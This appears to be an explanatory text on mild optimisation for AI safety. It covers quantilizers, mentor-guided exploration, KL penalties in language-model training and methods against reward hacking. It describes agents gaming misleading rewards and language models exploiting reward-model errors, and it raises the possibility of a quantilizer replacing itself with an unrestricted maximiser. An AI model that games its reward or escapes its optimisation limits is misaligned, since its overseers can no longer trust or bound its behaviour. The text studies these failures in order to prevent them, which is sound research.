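No other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. Since all the harm might come from a single action, a method that guarantees the limit for every possible kind of harm cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this constraint by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it allows.

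The next table shows how the choice of q affects usefulness and risk if the utility of the base's actions follows a normal distribution and one action in 100,000 is catastrophic:

| q | Average utility, in standard deviations above the base | Highest risk per choice | Highest risk over 1,000 independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.1% | 63% |
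| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1% | Nearly 100% |

Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the risk per choice by ten but adds less utility than the one before.

### Repeated choices

Repetition is more dangerous when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a program makes twenty yes-or-no choices, with both answers equally likely under the base. A particular damaging sequence then has a base probability of about one in a million. If the program quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.5, it always gives the higher-ranked answer. This at most doubles the probability of any single answer, but if the higher-ranked answers form the damaging sequence, the program produces it every time, which is about a million times as often as under the base.

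The program could instead treat all twenty answers as one choice, which would at most double the probability of any sequence. But quantilizing whole sequences makes an agent much less useful. For 1,000 independent decisions with q = 0.01, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately gains about 2,700 standard deviations of one decision's utility over the base, while an agent that quantilizes the whole sequence gains about 84.

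Separate choices are acceptable if the total harm is the sum of the harms at each step, because the expected total is then still at most 1/q times that of the base. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar assumption to extend the method to environments in which each action affects later ones. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the extension is not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal policy. However, it is hard to know whether harms actually add up in this way.

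### When the base is poor

A quantilizer can multiply the risk in its base distribution by up to 1/q. If one in 1,000 actions drawn from that distribution is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 10 percent chance of choosing a catastrophic action each time it acts.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what the guarantee requires. Carey splits the true value of an action into the explicit reward that the agent sees and an implicit reward that its designers left out. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages −k under the base, then

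true value ≥ average explicit reward of the best fraction q − k/q.

With k = 0.05, an agent that chooses from its best 10 percent of actions, which average 8 in explicit reward, has a guaranteed true value of 7.5. If it chooses only from its best 1 percent, which average 9, the guarantee falls to 4, so stronger optimisation can make the worst case worse. *Another view of quantilizers* adds that the agent should do nothing if it cannot guarantee a positive value.

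The guarantee weakens when designers may have left out benefits as well as harms. An average implicit reward close to zero may then hide large harms offset by large benefits, and a quantilizer might select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. If the implicit reward can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With c = 1 and q = 0.1, it falls by 9, from 7.5 to −1.5. If implicit rewards have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the base guarantees anything. This is a serious problem for ambitious tasks, where ordinary-looking actions can have very good or very bad effects far in the future.

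Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a maximiser learned to lean and fall over. In another, a pinball program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In the third, a car was rewarded for its distance to the right instead of for reaching the finish quickly. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than maximisers in all three.

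The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the hopping-robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which is true of the maximisers but not of imitation. Quantilization worked best with the hopping robot, although the theory covered only the pinball task.

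A quantilizer can also work without human demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that gets an inflated reward in the shower. A maximiser would go to the shower and stay there. The paper's quantilizing agent explores until it has found all the places with a high observed reward, then picks one at random. If 200 places qualify and only the shower is misleading, the robot ends up there one time in 200. This works because misleading places are rare. Giving every outcome an equal chance does not protect in this way when dangerous outcomes are numerous, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilizers of this kind in the retargetability results.

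### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee after proving that thorough exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates a learner. Unlike quantilizers, which limit how hard an agent optimises, Mentee limits only how it explores. At each step, either a mentor or Mentee chooses the action. When Mentee chooses, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs.

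Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor act. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about its environment and the mentor's policy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of deferring falls to zero, and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but people must be able to trust it to avoid disasters.

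Mentee may do better than its mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. For example, it might never learn about an excellent action that its mentor never takes.

The ideal version of Mentee considers every computable environment, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation on a 10 × 10 grid. Some squares gave rewards of 1, and others were traps. An agent that entered a trap received −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps.

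Cohen and colleagues do not claim that Mentee is safe overall. It may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while maximising reward. They also consider a mentor that only vetoes dangerous actions, which would interfere less. But a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise it as dangerous. That person could be a safe mentor but could not be relied on to veto dangerous actions.

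### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models use a related safeguard. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to maximise

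average learned reward − β × KL(trained model, base model).

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the trained model than under the base model, averaged over the trained model's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

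base probability × exp(learned reward / β).

This is the rule for a noisily rational agent at temperature β, except that the options start with their base probabilities instead of equal weights. Unlike a quantilizer, it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become. If a harmful answer has a base probability of one in 100,000 and the reward model wrongly scores it 20 points above all the others, the results are:

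| Strength of the penalty (β) | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.007% |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give this answer at most 0.1 percent of the time, however large the error in its score.

The penalty therefore works only if large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that it fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, if the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³, errors above 1,000 have a base probability of one in a billion. A model that gives only answers with errors that large has a KL divergence of about 20.7. With β = 10, its penalty is about 207, but it gains more than 1,000 points of learned reward, even if its answers are useless. Raising β only increases the size and rarity of the errors needed for the gain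 to exceed the penalty. With normally distributed errors, the penalty grows with the square of the average error and soon outweighs the gain.

The paper also tested a simpler method, which draws N candidates from a base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any candidate at most N times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so 100 candidates give the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Each score was the sum of a candidate's true utility and an error, and N ranged up to 65,536. When the errors followed a normal distribution, the true utility of the selected candidate rose steadily with N. With the most extreme error distribution tested, it never rose significantly above zero, so a limit on harm does not ensure that the selected action is better than a random one.

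The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a penalised agent comes close to the best true performance only if its reference policy or its reward function is already good enough. Weakening the penalty gives the agent more room both to improve on a poor reference policy and to exploit errors in the reward function.

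Staying close to the base also preserves some of its faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that with any KL penalty, lowering the chance of bad answers eventually lowers the total return, which includes the penalty. If the base gives a bad answer 1 percent of the time and the reward model scores it 3 points below the others, the best policy with β = 1 still gives it 0.05 percent of the time.

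Recent work has tried other ways to keep training within trusted limits. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features are unusual compared with those of the original model's answers, because the reward model's scores are less certain for such answers. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of a model's updates changes much more when it learns to hack its reward. Restricting updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the hacking in mathematical tasks and better preserved performance.

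*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model regularly checks during training for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. Without these penalties, training for counselling and creative writing kept raising the learned reward but eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. The habits spread to most answers and to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results. Because this method corrects the goal as training proceeds, it depends on finding each problem, whereas a quantilizer's limit also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

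### Chosen limits and accidental ones

Random mistakes also keep an agent short of the optimum, but they do not make it mild. Suppose a noisily rational agent at temperature 1 can choose among 1,000 ordinary plans worth 10 each and 999,000 destructive plans worth 5 each. It chooses a destructive plan 87 percent of the time, because there are so many of them. If the agent instead started from a base distribution that gave the destructive plans a combined probability of one in 100,000, then by the same rule it would choose a destructive plan less than once in ten million decisions. Both agents have the same temperature, so the second is safer because of its base distribution.

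Accidental limits also tend to disappear as developers make an agent more capable. A chosen limit can remain, but only if the agent keeps following its rule. A quantilizer might by chance choose an action that replaces it with a maximiser, and the limit would then no longer apply. If the base distribution gives such an action a probability of one in 100,000 and q = 0.01, the chance of this happening within 1,000 choices can be as high as 63 percent.

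A mild agent must also carry out its rule correctly. If a fault makes the quantilizer act as an unrestricted maximiser in one choice in a hundred, and the highest-scoring plan is catastrophic, the upper bound on the risk per choice rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. As Carey notes, a real quantilizer usually has only samples from its base distribution and learns to imitate the best of them approximately, so it may fall short of the theorem's guarantee.

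Errors in a learned base are particularly serious because the quantilizer magnifies them. If the learned base mistakenly assigns 0.1 percent probability to catastrophic actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take one 10 percent of the time. Testing is a weak defence against such small errors. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one base action in 100,000 is catastrophic, testers would have to examine about 300,000 sampled actions and find none catastrophic.
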